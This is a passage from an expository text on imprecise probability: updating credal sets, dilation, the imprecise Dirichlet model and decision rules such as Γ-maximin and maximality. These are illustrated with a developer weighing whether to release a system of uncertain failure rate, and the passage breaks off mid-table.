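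One defence of treating money as if it were utility is to keep the stakes small. Miranda's contestant has already won €50,000 before he reaches the urn, and Miranda explains in a footnote that this is meant to justify the assumption. Vicig and Seidenfeld argue more generally that limiting the size of gains and losses leaves the requirements of coherence unchanged, so one can set the limit low enough for utility to be nearly proportional to money. This works well for finding out what somebody believes, because (0.01, −0.49) gives the same upper limit of 2% as (1, −49). It does not help with the release itself, because that possible loss cannot be made smaller. The developer has to express the loss in utility before the calculation begins, and the accuracy of the answer, −10, depends on the accuracy of the −990 figure.

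If the developer's utility function is known, the repair is simply to convert the money payoffs into utility, apply the axioms there, and convert the results back. Miranda and Zaffalon show that this procedure is a special case of their more general theory, but they doubt that a utility function is always enough. Their main example is a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In its usual form, many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both preferences. The options in the first choice share an 89% chance of one million. Without that shared chance, the first preference implies that an 11% chance of one million is worth more than a 10% chance of five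 million, which contradicts the second preference.

Miranda and Zaffalon therefore replace the scaling and addition axioms with a closure operator, a general rule of inference that takes a set of accepted gambles and returns everything that follows from them. They require only that the result includes the original gambles, that accepting more never implies less, and that applying the rule twice adds nothing new. In *Function-coherent gambles*, Wheeler (2025) calls the case for linear utility "thin". He takes an intermediate approach, letting people combine gambles after passing the payoffs through a utility curve. His representation theorem yields a single way of weighing the outcomes, whereas the envelope theorem yields a set.

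Weaker axioms support fewer inferences. Under the weakest rule that Miranda and Zaffalon consider, accepting a gamble commits an assessor only to gambles that pay at least as much in every outcome. An assessor who accepts (1, −49) and (−1, 999) is then no longer committed to (5, −200), or to release with 10 units of compensation. Worse, the assessor can accept both (1, −49) and (−1, 24) without breaking the rule, although the first bet makes sense only if the probability of failure is at most 2% and the second only if it is at least 4%. Scaling and addition are needed to combine these bets into a loss that exposes the contradiction.

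## Learning from evidence with a set of priors

The bets in the running example reflect the assessor's beliefs before the trial starts. Suppose the trial is now a week old and a monitoring tool has raised a warning. The assessor knows that the tool raises a warning with probability 90% if a serious failure is coming and 10% if not. The prior probability of failure, $p$, could still be anything from 0.1% to 2%.

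The simplest response is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set separately. A prior probability of $p$ then becomes

$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.1(1-p)} = \frac{9p}{1+8p}.$$

The posterior probability rises with $p$, so only the two ends of the prior interval need checking. After the warning, the posterior interval runs from about 0.9% to 15.5%. Without a warning, it would have run from about 0.01% to 0.23%.

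### Bets that may be called off

Walley gets the same answer from prices. Take a ticket that pays 1 unit if the system fails, and suppose the assessor agrees today to buy it for $c$ on condition that the deal is off if there is no warning. For any gamble $f$ and event $B$, write $B(f-c)$ for the gamble that pays $f - c$ if $B$ occurs and nothing otherwise. The *generalised Bayes rule* defines the lower expectation of $f$ given $B$ as the price $c$ for which

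$$\underline{E}\big(B(f-c)\big) = 0.$$

To see why this agrees with updating each distribution, note that under any distribution $p$ in the credal set

$$E_p\big(B(f-c)\big) = p(B)\,\big(E_p(f \mid B) - c\big).$$

Let $m$ be the smallest value of $E_p(f \mid B)$ over the set, and suppose the lower probability of $B$ is positive. If $c$ is below $m$, the right-hand side is at least $\underline{P}(B)(m-c)$ for every distribution, which is positive. If $c$ is above $m$, the right-hand side is negative for the distribution that gives $m$. So the smallest value of the right-hand side over the set is 0 only when $c = m$. For the ticket, that price is about 0.009, which matches the 0.9% above.

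*Imprecise probability theory* (Miranda and Destercke, 2014) distinguishes the price a person would agree to today for a bet that is called off unless $B$ occurs from the price the same person would pay after learning $B$. The rule assumes that the two prices are equal, which is Walley's updating principle. This is a reasonable demand on somebody who learns $B$ and nothing else, but the four axioms for desirable gambles do not imply it.

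Keeping only the intervals lost information about the football match. It can also lose information after an update, even if it lost none before. Suppose somebody reports that at least one of the two fair tosses with an unknown connection came up heads. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads are equally probable under every distribution in the set, so a bet that gains 1 on heads-then-tails and loses 1 on tails-then-heads is worth 0. The updated intervals for the three remaining outcomes do not preserve this equality, so someone who kept only those intervals would put the bet's value anywhere from −1/2 to 1/2.

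### Events with a lower probability of zero

If some distribution gives $B$ probability 0, the right-hand side of the equation above is 0 for that distribution whatever $c$ is. Every sufficiently low price then satisfies the generalised Bayes rule, so the rule no longer determines a unique price.

Miranda and Destercke describe two conventions for updating in this case. *Regular extension* drops the distributions that gave $B$ probability 0 and updates the others. *Natural extension* takes the most cautious price, which is the lowest payoff of $f$ in $B$. Given that the two tosses match, regular extension gives two heads the probability of exactly 1/2 mentioned earlier, while natural extension gives the interval from 0 to 1. With continuous measurements, each exact reading usually has probability 0 under every distribution, so regular extension has no distributions left to update. Walley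 points out that ordinary probability theory has the same problem.

### Dilation

The two tosses also show something stranger, even when every observation has a positive probability. Let $q$ be the probability that the tosses match. Each toss is fair, so the joint probabilities are

| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | $q/2$ | $(1-q)/2$ |
| First toss tails | $(1-q)/2$ | $q/2$ |

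Suppose $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Before the first toss is seen, the probability that the second lands heads is $q/2 + (1-q)/2$, which is exactly 1/2. After the first toss is seen, that probability is $q$ if the first landed heads and $1-q$ if it landed tails. Either way, the interval is now 0 to 1.

This effect is *dilation*. An experiment dilates an event $E$ if, for every possible result $H$,

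$$\underline{P}(E \mid H) < \underline{P}(E) \le \overline{P}(E) < \overline{P}(E \mid H).$$

The developer's two safeguards, with breakdown probabilities of 2% and 5%, behave in the same way. If the weaker one breaks down, the probability that the stronger one does too is between 0 and 40% (0.02/0.05). If the weaker one holds, that probability is between 0 and about 2.1%. Either observation replaces the original 2% with an interval that contains it.

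No experiment with finitely many results can be certain to narrow the range of probabilities for $E$ from both ends. Under any single distribution, the probability of $E$ is an average of its probabilities after the various results. The lower probability of $E$ before the experiment is therefore at least as high as the smallest lower probability after it, so the results cannot all raise it. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives more general conditions that rule out guaranteed narrowing of this kind under the generalised Bayes rule.

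In 1993, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman gave conditions for dilation. An experiment dilates $E$ if, for every result $H$, $E$ and $H$ are negatively correlated under one of the distributions that give $E$ its lowest probability, and positively correlated under one of those that give $E$ its highest probability. Negative correlation means that $p(E \mid H)$ is below $p(E)$, which was already the lowest value, so the lowest probability falls. The highest probability rises for the same reason. In the coin example, every distribution gives heads on the second toss probability 1/2, so values of $q$ on either side of 1/2 provide both correlations. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also showed that if an experiment dilates $E$ and the set of distributions is closed and convex, then for each result the set must contain a distribution under which $E$ and that result are independent.

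Pedersen and Wheeler conclude in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation requires evidence that leaves open some dependence between the events. If the person knows that the tosses are independent, $q$ is 1/2 and nothing dilates. Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed that dilation occurs exactly when a simple condition, based on correlations near the updated extremes, holds. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) disproved this in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* by building a set from two distributions over four outcomes that meets the condition without dilating. The event's probability starts between 1/4 and 5/8, and after one of the two results it lies between 3/11 and 5/6, so the lower end has gone up.

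### Should evidence make beliefs vaguer?

The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation shows that something is wrong with sets of probabilities. In his example, you have no idea whether some proposition is true. White paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He then writes the proposition on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the proposition facing up. You now know that the coin landed heads only if the proposition is true, so your probability of heads goes from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. White objects that you seem to have learned nothing about the coin.

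The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that the toss is irrelevant only if the proposition has probability exactly 1/2. Anyone who was sure the proposition was true would rightly conclude that the coin had landed heads. The safeguards example makes this easier to accept, because if one safeguard fails and nobody knows whether the two share a weakness, the earlier figure of 2% for the other looks much less reliable.

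White also argues from the principle that present beliefs should match the beliefs one expects to have later. You know in advance that your interval will be 0 to 1 whichever side lands up, so by this principle it should be 0 to 1 already. In the version with two tosses, the intervals after heads and after tails are the same but the sets are different, because a distribution that gives $q$ after heads gives $1-q$ after tails. These average to 1/2 for every $q$, so each distribution in the set satisfies the principle. The interval appears to violate it because it leaves out the link between $q$ and $1-q$.

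A harder problem is that free information can seem harmful. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 unit if the second toss lands heads. Before the first toss, buying it has an expected value of +0.1 under every distribution. After the first toss, the expected value ranges from −0.4 to +0.6 across the distributions, and a person who judges bets by their lowest expected value will refuse the ticket. That person would do better not to see the first toss, and might even pay to avoid seeing it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this conflicts with a result of Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good that free information is worth acquiring before a decision. The person could decide beforehand to buy the ticket whatever the first toss shows, which keeps the expected value of +0.1, but following this plan means ignoring the updated interval after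 the toss.

Another option is to change the updating rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares the generalised Bayes rule with two others, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule. Dempster's rule divides the upper probability that both events occur by the upper probability of the observed one, and the Geometric rule does the same with lower probabilities. Neither helps with the coin. The first toss has an exact probability of 1/2, and both rules again give an interval from 0 to 1. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, at the cost of conflict with Bayes' rule. (The infra-Bayesian update, designed for learning agents, keeps track of payoffs in the cases that did not occur.)

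More data may not cure the problem either. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some models dilation persists as the sample grows without limit.

### Why complete ignorance never learns

Suppose an assessor considers only two hypotheses about a system: it is faulty and fails on 1% of runs, or it is sound and never fails. The system then completes 1,000 runs without a failure. A faulty system would do this with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.000043. If the prior probability of "faulty" is $\pi$, the posterior is

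$$\frac{0.000043\,\pi}{0.000043\,\pi + (1-\pi)}.$$

An assessor who started with a prior of 1/2 is now almost certain that the system is sound. For an assessor who had no prior information, and so admitted every $\pi$ from 0 to 1, the evidence has not narrowed that range, because the posterior is continuous in $\pi$ and still takes every value from 0 to 1. For example, a prior with odds of 2.3 million to one on "faulty" still gives a posterior probability of about 99% that the system is faulty.

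Excluding the priors 0 and 1, which no evidence can change, does not help. Enough evidence will shift any other prior, but after any number of runs, some priors are so close to 0 or 1 that they have barely changed. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that it arises with any two competing hypotheses and any evidence that is possible under both.

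Walley did not find this troubling. In a passage the entry quotes from his 1991 book, he calls vacuous models, in which the prices reflect no information, "rather trivial". He thought it appropriate that they should have trivial consequences, and he recommended priors that are close to vacuous instead. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. A third approach, inspired by work of Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, drops priors under which the evidence was extremely improbable. Here this would remove the stubborn priors, because they made 1,000 clean runs extremely improbable, but somebody would have to choose the threshold.

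### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a nearly vacuous set of priors that does learn. His example is a bag of marbles whose colours nobody knows in advance. Let $\theta_k$ be the true proportion of colour $k$. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard prior for such proportions, with density

$$h(\theta) \propto \prod_k \theta_k^{\,s t_k - 1}, \qquad s > 0,\; t_k > 0,\; \sum_k t_k = 1.$$

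Here $t_k$ is the proportion of colour $k$ that the prior leads one to expect, and $s$ determines how strongly the prior resists the data. After $n$ draws, of which $a_k$ had colour $k$, the probability that the next marble has colour $k$ is

$$\frac{a_k + s\,t_k}{n + s}.$$

The *imprecise Dirichlet model* fixes $s$ and admits every choice of the $t_k$. Before any draws, the probability of each colour runs from 0 to 1. Afterwards its bounds are

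$$\underline{P} = \frac{a_k}{n+s}, \qquad \overline{P} = \frac{a_k + s}{n+s}.$$

The parameter $s$ acts as a number of hypothetical extra observations. For the lower bound, none of them has colour $k$, and for the upper bound, all of them do. The interval has width $s/(n+s)$, so $s$ is also the number of real observations needed to halve the initial width (Bernard, 2006, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*). The model can therefore distinguish the two coins introduced earlier. With $s = 2$, a coin that landed heads 50 times in 100 gets an interval of about 0.49 to 0.51, and an untossed coin gets 0 to 1.

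Suppose the first six marbles include one red. With $s = 2$, the probability that the next is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would say 2/8 after sorting the marbles into "red" and "other", but 2/9 after sorting them into red, blue and green. Walley's interval is the same for both. He required that if nobody knows which colours are possible, the answer should not depend on how they are listed.

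For safety tests the categories are "failure" and "no failure". After 1,000 trials without a failure, $s = 2$ gives a probability of failure on the next trial between

$$\frac{0}{1002} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2}{1002} \approx 0.2\%.$$

The lower bound stays at 0 until a failure occurs. The tester needs about $s/u$ failure-free trials to bring the upper bound down to a small target $u$, which is 2 million trials for a target of one in a million. The calculation assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. If users treat the system differently from the testers, the 0.2% doesn't apply.

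### How much judgement does the model need?

The table shows the assumption behind each value of $s$ and how $s$ affects the answer. The first column of results gives the smallest probability, before any data, that two trials will have the same result, which is $(s/2+1)/(s+1)$ for two categories.

| $s$ | Lowest initial probability that two trials agree | Highest probability of failure on the next trial, after 1,000 clean ones | Highest probability of at least one failure in the next 1,000 |
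|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.2% | 75% |
| 10 | 55% | 1.0% | 99.9% |

So the model does not represent complete ignorance. With $s = 2$, a person who claims to know nothing about the next trial is still committed to a probability of at least 2/3 that the first two trials will agree. This commitment makes learning possible. As $s$ grows, this minimum probability falls towards 1/2 and the model approaches the set of all priors, which allows no learning. As $s$ approaches 0, a single failure makes another practically certain.

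The 0.2% upper bound applies to a single trial. The last column shows that the bound rises to 75% over another thousand trials.

Bernard suggests $s = 1$ or $s = 2$, because the set should be large enough to include the priors that other statisticians recommend for ignorance. With two categories, the set includes the uniform prior when $s = 2$. Conventional tests provide another argument. Suppose a system succeeds 8 times out of 10, and a statistician tests the hypothesis that its true success rate is at most 1/2. The usual measure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rate were exactly 1/2. The p-value ranges from 1.1% to 5.5%, depending on how the experimenter decided when to stop and whether "extreme" includes the observed result itself, so it can fall on either side of the customary 5% limit. With $s = 1$, the lower and upper posterior probabilities of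 the hypothesis are exactly these two figures. Walley later extended the result to a broad class of stopping rules, and Bernard takes this as a strong reason for choosing $s$ no smaller than 1.

These arguments narrow the choice of $s$ but don't settle it, and for failure-free tests, raising $s$ from 1 to 2 roughly doubles the upper bound. Restricting the expected proportions $t_k$ matters even more, and an earlier version of the model, in Walley's 1991 book, let the user do this as well. If the assessor's prior knowledge justifies an expected failure rate of at most 2%, then with $s = 2$ the upper bound after 1,000 clean trials is 0.04/1002, or about 0.004%. This is fifty times lower than the bound without that limit, from the same test results. Conservative Bayesian inference, which software assessors use, starts from a few such stated beliefs and considers every prior that fits them.

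### Criticisms of the model

One objection is that the model ignores how varied the data are. Suppose six draws from one bag produced six different colours, and six draws from another were all blue. With $s = 2$, the probability that the next marble will have a new colour is between 0 and 1/4 for both bags, although most people would expect a new colour from the first bag much sooner. Walley's invariance requirement leads to this result because, once the marbles are sorted into "colours already seen" and "new colours", the count is six to nil in both cases. He defends the requirement by arguing that people often can't say which outcomes are possible, but the example suggests that it discards useful evidence. Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* develops an alternative that makes no assumption about the number of categories and predicts future observations without Dirichlet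 priors.

A more serious difficulty for safety work is that tests can miss failures. Suppose a monitor records a failing run as clean with some small probability $\varepsilon$. With perfect monitoring, 1,000 clean records would rule out a system that fails every time, but with this monitor such a system would produce them with probability $\varepsilon^{1000}$, which is tiny but not 0. As the expected failure rate $t$ approaches 1, the prior concentrates on systems that almost always fail, and some prior in the set outweighs the data. The interval is therefore still 0 to 1 after 1,000 clean records, or any larger number, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

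Walley's answer to belief inertia, that the set of priors was too close to vacuous for the evidence available, also applies here. If the assessor rules out expected failure rates above 1/2, then with $s = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the upper bound after 1,000 clean records is about 0.1%. The assessor then has to justify the limit of 1/2 with something other than the test records.

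## Rules for choosing when expected values are intervals

A developer may have to decide while the evidence still leaves a wide probability interval. In the running example, the probability $p$ of a serious failure is between 0.1% and 2%, and the developer can release the system, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. Release is the gamble (10, −990) from earlier. Suppose the restrictions change the gamble to (3, −347) and holding the system back is worth 0. The expected value is then $10 - 1000p$ for release and $3 - 350p$ for restricted release.

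| Option | Value if $p$ = 0.1% | Value if $p$ = 2% | Largest regret (defined below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 | −10 | 10 |
| Restricted release | 2.65 | −4 | 6.35 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares a set of distributions to a committee whose members each hold one of them. Here, members with a $p$ below 1% vote for release, those with a $p$ above 1% vote for holding, and nobody votes for restricted release. Theorists have proposed rules for breaking such a deadlock, but the rules differ on all three options.

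### Rules that pick one option

*Γ-maximin* picks the option with the highest lower expectation. (Γ is a traditional name for the set of distributions.) The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. The lower expectations here are −10, −4 and 0, so the rule selects holding. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes it as the best play in a game against nature, in which nature picks the worst distribution for the player. That is a natural assumption about an attacker, but ordinary faults don't respond to the developer's choice, so for them the rule needs another justification, such as a duty to guarantee a minimum expected result.

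Leonid Hurwicz's rule also takes the best case into account. It gives the lower expectation a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which measures pessimism, and picks the option with the highest value of

$$w\,\underline{E}(f) + (1-w)\,\overline{E}(f).$$

The weighted value is $9 - 19w$ for release, $2.65 - 6.65w$ for restricted release, and 0 for holding. The choice switches from release to holding at $w = 9/19$, or about 0.47. Restricted release is better than release only when $w$ exceeds about 0.51, where both are worse than holding. All three options are at their best at 0.1% and at their worst at 2%, so weighting the two ends is the same as using the single probability $0.001 + 0.019w$, which reaches the break-even point of 1% at $w = 9/19$.

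Setting $w = 1$ in Hurwicz's rule gives Γ-maximin. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) shows how extreme this setting is with an example in which one action has an expected value between 4.8 and 6, and another has one between 4.7 and 950. Γ-maximin picks the first because its worst case is 0.1 units better, while Hurwicz's rule picks the second at any weight below about 0.9999. The drawback of Hurwicz's rule is that somebody has to choose the weight. A developer and a regulator could agree on all the evidence and still choose weights on either side of 9/19.

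*Minimax regret*, which goes back to Savage, compares each option with what the developer could have had instead. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty*, define the largest regret of an option $a$ as

$$\max_{a' \ne a} \overline{E}(a' - a),$$

which is the most that the developer could expect to gain by swapping $a$ for an alternative. If $p$ is 2%, release does 10 units worse than holding. If $p$ is 0.1%, holding does 9 units worse than release. Restricted release falls short by 6.35 units in the good case and by 4 in the bad one, so minimax regret picks it. The rule suits somebody who will have to answer for lost benefits as well as for harm. It can pick an option that no committee member would vote for, because an option that is never the best may also never be far from the best.

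Adding an option that seems irrelevant can change which option the rule picks. Suppose the developer also considers an open release with no monitoring, worth $15 - 2000p$. Its largest regret is 25, so the rule would never pick it. But it is worth 13 when $p$ is 0.1%, which raises the largest regret of restricted release to 10.35 and that of holding to 13. The largest regret of ordinary release is still 10, so the rule now picks ordinary release, a less cautious choice than before.

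Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, shows the same reversal with a choice of shares and regards it as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret. He also reports a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz about choice under complete ignorance, where people know nothing about which outcome will occur. Their axioms, which rule out such reversals, imply that a choice may depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. Denœux takes this as a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. The theorem applies to complete ignorance, but a developer who has an interval for $p$ knows more than that.

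### Rules that can leave several options open

The other rules only remove options that fail a test, and they leave the rest permitted.

*Interval dominance* removes an option if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of some alternative. The intervals here are −10 to 9, −4 to 2.65, and exactly 0. They all overlap, so the developer may choose any of the three. Interval dominance is a weak test, because one option can be better than another under every distribution even though their intervals overlap. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 for heads and nothing for tails, and another pays 4.1 for heads and loses 0.3 for tails. Their expected values run from 1.12 to 2.80 and from about 0.93 to 2.78. These intervals overlap, but both expected values rise with the probability of heads, and the first bet is worth at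 least 0.02 more at every probability in the range.

Walley's rule, *maximality*, corrects this by comparing options under the same distribution. It removes an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. This excludes the second coin bet but none of the developer's options, because the ranking of each pair of those options reverses somewhere in the interval: at 1% for release and holding, at about 0.86% for restricted release and holding, and at about 1.08% for release and restricted release.

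*E-admissibility*, which Levi advocated, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Restricted release beats holding only when $p$ is below 0.86% and beats release only when $p$ is above 1.08%, so it is never best. The rule therefore excludes it and permits both release and holding.

| Rule | What it permits here | Test or goal |
|---|---|---|
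| Γ-maximin | Hold | Highest worst-case expected value |
| Hurwicz | Release if $w$ is below 9/19, hold if it is above | Highest weighted average of worst and best case |
| Minimax regret | Restricted release | Smallest worst-case shortfall |
| Interval dominance | All three | No alternative's worst case beats the option's best case |
| Maximality | All three | No single alternative is better under every distribution |
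| E-admissibility | Release or hold | Best under at least one distribution |

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal, that every maximal option survives interval dominance, and that a Γ-maximin choice is always maximal. Nakharutai and colleagues prove that a minimax regret choice is always maximal too. So is a choice made by Hurwicz's rule, because an option that is better under every distribution has both a higher lower expectation and a higher upper one. But a Γ-maximin choice need not be E-admissible. In Troffaes's coin example, the Γ-maximin choice is a guaranteed payoff of 2.35, although at every probability of heads one of two other bets has a higher expected value.

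The rules also differ in how much computation they need when there are many options. For $n$ options, interval dominance requires computing $2n$ lower or upper expectations, and maximality requires $n^2 - n$. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first as a quick filter, since it never removes an option that either of the stricter tests would keep.

### Maximality or E-admissibility?

Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility because of how the options compare when people can randomise. Suppose the developer releases the system with probability 35% and otherwise holds it. The expected value is $3.5 - 350p$, which is 0.5 more than that of restricted release, whatever $p$ is. Few regulators would let a developer make a safety decision at random. But if the developer could release to 35% of the users, and gains and losses both shrank in proportion, the result would be the gamble (3.5, −346.5),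 which is better than (3, −347) in both outcomes. Excluding restricted release can therefore be useful, since it gives the developer a reason to look for a better way of restricting. If no such mixture is available, the argument is much weaker.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends maximality in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), a paper about choosing charities when the long-run effects are unknown. He points out that E-admissibility doesn't reduce to comparisons between pairs. Under that rule, the developer may choose restricted release when the only alternative is holding, and also when the only alternative is release, but not when both are available. Mogensen counts this against the rule. It seems less odd given that holding is better than restricted release in one part of the interval and release is better in the rest, so restricted release is never the best of the three.

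Mogensen also argues that E-admissibility rules out the common choices in Ellsberg's urn problem, because no single distribution supports both of them. This objection works only if one distribution has to justify both choices. Each choice on its own is best under some distribution in the set, and Troffaes notes that the two rules always agree when there are only two options.

A permissive rule assumes that somebody can make the remaining choice on other grounds. Maximality can permit every option on a long list, which is of little help to a person who has to inspect them. Nakharutai and colleagues therefore designed rules that return at most $k$ options. One of them picks the shortlist that minimises regret when an opponent may choose any option left off it. With $k = 1$, this rule gives the developer restricted release. With $k = 2$, it gives release and holding, and restricted release drops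 out. The best single compromise is thus not always on the best shortlist. (Some critics think that permissive rules allow too much, and Adam Elga has argued that they let a person turn down a certain gain.)

### How the set determines the Γ-maximin choice

If the upper limit on $p$ is $u$, Γ-maximin compares $10 - 1000u$, $3 - 350u$ and 0. It recommends releasing if $u$ is below 1% and holding if $u$ is above 1%. The lower limit has no effect. Under this rule, a developer whose evidence puts $p$ between 0.1% and 0.5% should release, with a lower expectation of 5 units. If one reviewer adds a scenario in which $p$ is 2%, the recommendation switches to holding, however weak the reviewer's case is. The rule cannot give a barely credible distribution less weight than a well-supported one, so somebody has to judge credibility earlier, when deciding which distributions belong in the set.

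The permissive rules (interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility) can only remove options as the set of probabilities shrinks. At an upper limit of 0.5%, for example, maximality permits only release. Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even when the developer knows nothing, and more evidence can replace that option with another. If a report gives only the Γ-maximin choice, "hold", readers can't tell whether the evidence shows that the system is dangerous or there is hardly any evidence. Reporting the maximal options as well would show which is true.

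Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, recommends Γ-maximin for a payer or regulator who needs a conclusion that holds under every distribution compatible with the evidence, but warns that it can be very conservative when the set of distributions is broad. He also asks analysts to choose the rule before they see the results. Otherwise, in the developer's case, someone who wants to release could pick a low Hurwicz weight, and someone who wants a compromise could pick minimax regret.

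Under his definition of the value of information, Γ-maximin can give a study no value even if it would reveal $p$ exactly before the decision. Suppose the developer's set contains every distribution over values of $p$ from 0.1% to 2%. Without the study, a developer who follows Γ-maximin holds the system back, which guarantees 0. With the study, the developer would release if $p$ turned out to be below 1%, but in the worst case $p$ is above 1%, so the guaranteed value is still 0 and the study is worth nothing. The same study would be worth about 2.1 units to a Bayesian who treats every $p$ in the interval as equally likely. A developer who follows Γ-maximin therefore needs some other reason to pay for the tests that could show the system to be safe, such as a regulator who demands them.

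### Expected value and precaution

An ordinary expected-value choice needs a single $p$. Averaging over the interval gives 1.05% or about 0.32%, depending on how the developer describes the uncertainty. As before, holding is best at 1.05% and release is best at 0.32%. Restricted release is not the best option at any value of $p$.

A strict precautionary rule ignores probabilities and considers only what could go wrong. One such rule, Abraham Wald's *maximin*, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −990, −347 and 0, so Wald's rule selects holding, as Γ-maximin does. The two rules always give the same result when the set contains every distribution, but evidence can narrow the set and change the result under Γ-maximin. Γ-maximin permits release once the upper limit on $p$ falls below 1%, which takes 199 comparable trials without a failure under the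 imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 2$. Wald's rule would still require holding, however many trials succeeded.

Wald's rule also favours caution only if the cautious option has no bad outcome of its own. Suppose that holding the system back could lead to an accident with a loss of 400 units, which even a restricted system would have prevented. The worst outcome of holding is now −400, and the rule switches to restricted release, however improbable the accident is. Γ-maximin would take its probability into account. Conservative Bayesian inference has a similar advantage because it makes cautious assumptions about the unknown prior but still uses the test results.

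### When the risk is known but severe

Γ-maximin protects against not knowing $p$, but gives no extra protection against a disaster whose probability is known. Suppose tests establish that $p$ is exactly 0.5%. The set then has one member, and all the rules except Wald's reduce to expected value. They favor release, which is worth 5 units on average despite a 1-in-200 chance of losing 990.

In October 2026, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, proposed a method that treats the two problems separately. For the severity of outcomes they use the *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average loss in the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases. For a loss $L$,

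$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \min_v \Big\{ v + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\, E\big[(L - v)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(L-v)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold $v$, or 0 if it doesn't. With $p$ at 0.5% and $\tau$ at 1%, half of the worst hundredth of cases are failures, so release has an average loss there of $(990 - 10)/2 = 490$. Restricted release loses 172 and holding loses nothing, so the developer holds. The measure is equivalent to a worst-case expected loss in which the probability of any outcome may be up to $1/\tau$ times as large. In this example it turns a failure probability of 0.5% into one of 50%.

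To deal with ignorance as well, Löhr and colleagues choose the action $a$ that minimises

$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{M}} E_q\big[(L_a - v)_+\big],$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a credal set and held-out data fix the threshold $v$. The fraction $\tau$ controls the aversion to severe losses. A separate cutoff controls the size of the set, which contains the distributions that explain the data at least a certain fraction as well as the best-fitting one. With $\tau = 1$ the method becomes Γ-maximin. With a cutoff of 1, only the best-fitting distribution remains and the method guards against severe losses alone.

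In Walley's framework, payoffs are in units of utility, so the −990 should already reflect how bad a failure would be. Adding a separate aversion to severe losses would count that severity twice, unless the decision-maker rejects expected utility even when the probabilities are known. The method makes more sense for payoffs in money or in a task's own score, which is how Löhr and colleagues use it.

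One experiment simulates a drive across a grid. A short route crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so the chance of crashing along the route is about 27%. The short route has an expected reward of 20.4, while a safe detour always earns 14. The agents plan from a fixed dataset in which each hazard cell appears between 1 and 50 times. An agent that maximises the estimated average reward crashed in about 27% of drives. A second agent guarded against severe losses but relied on point estimates, so it drove into the hazard when the data contained too few crashes. The agent with credal sets never crashed. After eight observations without a crash, for example, its set still included crash probabilities of up to 21% per cell.

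On a larger map, the second agent kept taking the shortcut until it had 67 observations of each hazard cell, and became fully safe only at 167. The credal agent again had no crashes. Its safety depended on plentiful data about the detour, because each cell there also has a small worst-case crash probability, and these add up along the route. The agent also gave up reward by taking the detour every time. All the hazards in these experiments were real, so the results don't show how long the agent would keep avoiding a harmless road.

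Löhr and colleagues also tested image classifiers on medical images that they distorted to imitate changed conditions. Their method matched or beat the other methods on the worst losses, and its lead grew as the distortion increased. They measured these losses with a scoring rule that sets no upper limit on the penalty for confident errors. Under the Brier score, which has a maximum penalty, the lead grew much less, so part of the large advantage comes from the choice of score.

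A simulated hospital triage illustrates the drawbacks of caution. Sending home a patient with sepsis incurs a loss of 20, while treating a healthy patient unnecessarily incurs a loss of 6 to 8. The training data contained only about six cases of an unusual form of sepsis. Compared with a classifier that minimises the estimated average loss, the method reduced the average loss in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to point estimates, or to credal sets from an ensemble of networks, also reduced the worst losses, but with roughly three times the average loss, because nearly every patient was sent to intensive care. With 30 cases of the unusual form instead of six, the advantage over the ensemble disappeared, and the average loss in the worst cases was 6.49 with the method and 6.36 with the ensemble.

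## Objections from refused gains and from choices left open

Critics of permissive rules such as maximality object that people who follow them can turn down a sure gain, and that the rules permit almost every choice once long-run effects count.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, makes the first objection with two bets on a proposition such as rain tomorrow. Somebody offers bet A to a person whose probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%, then offers bet B immediately after the person has decided on A.

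| | Rain | No rain | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
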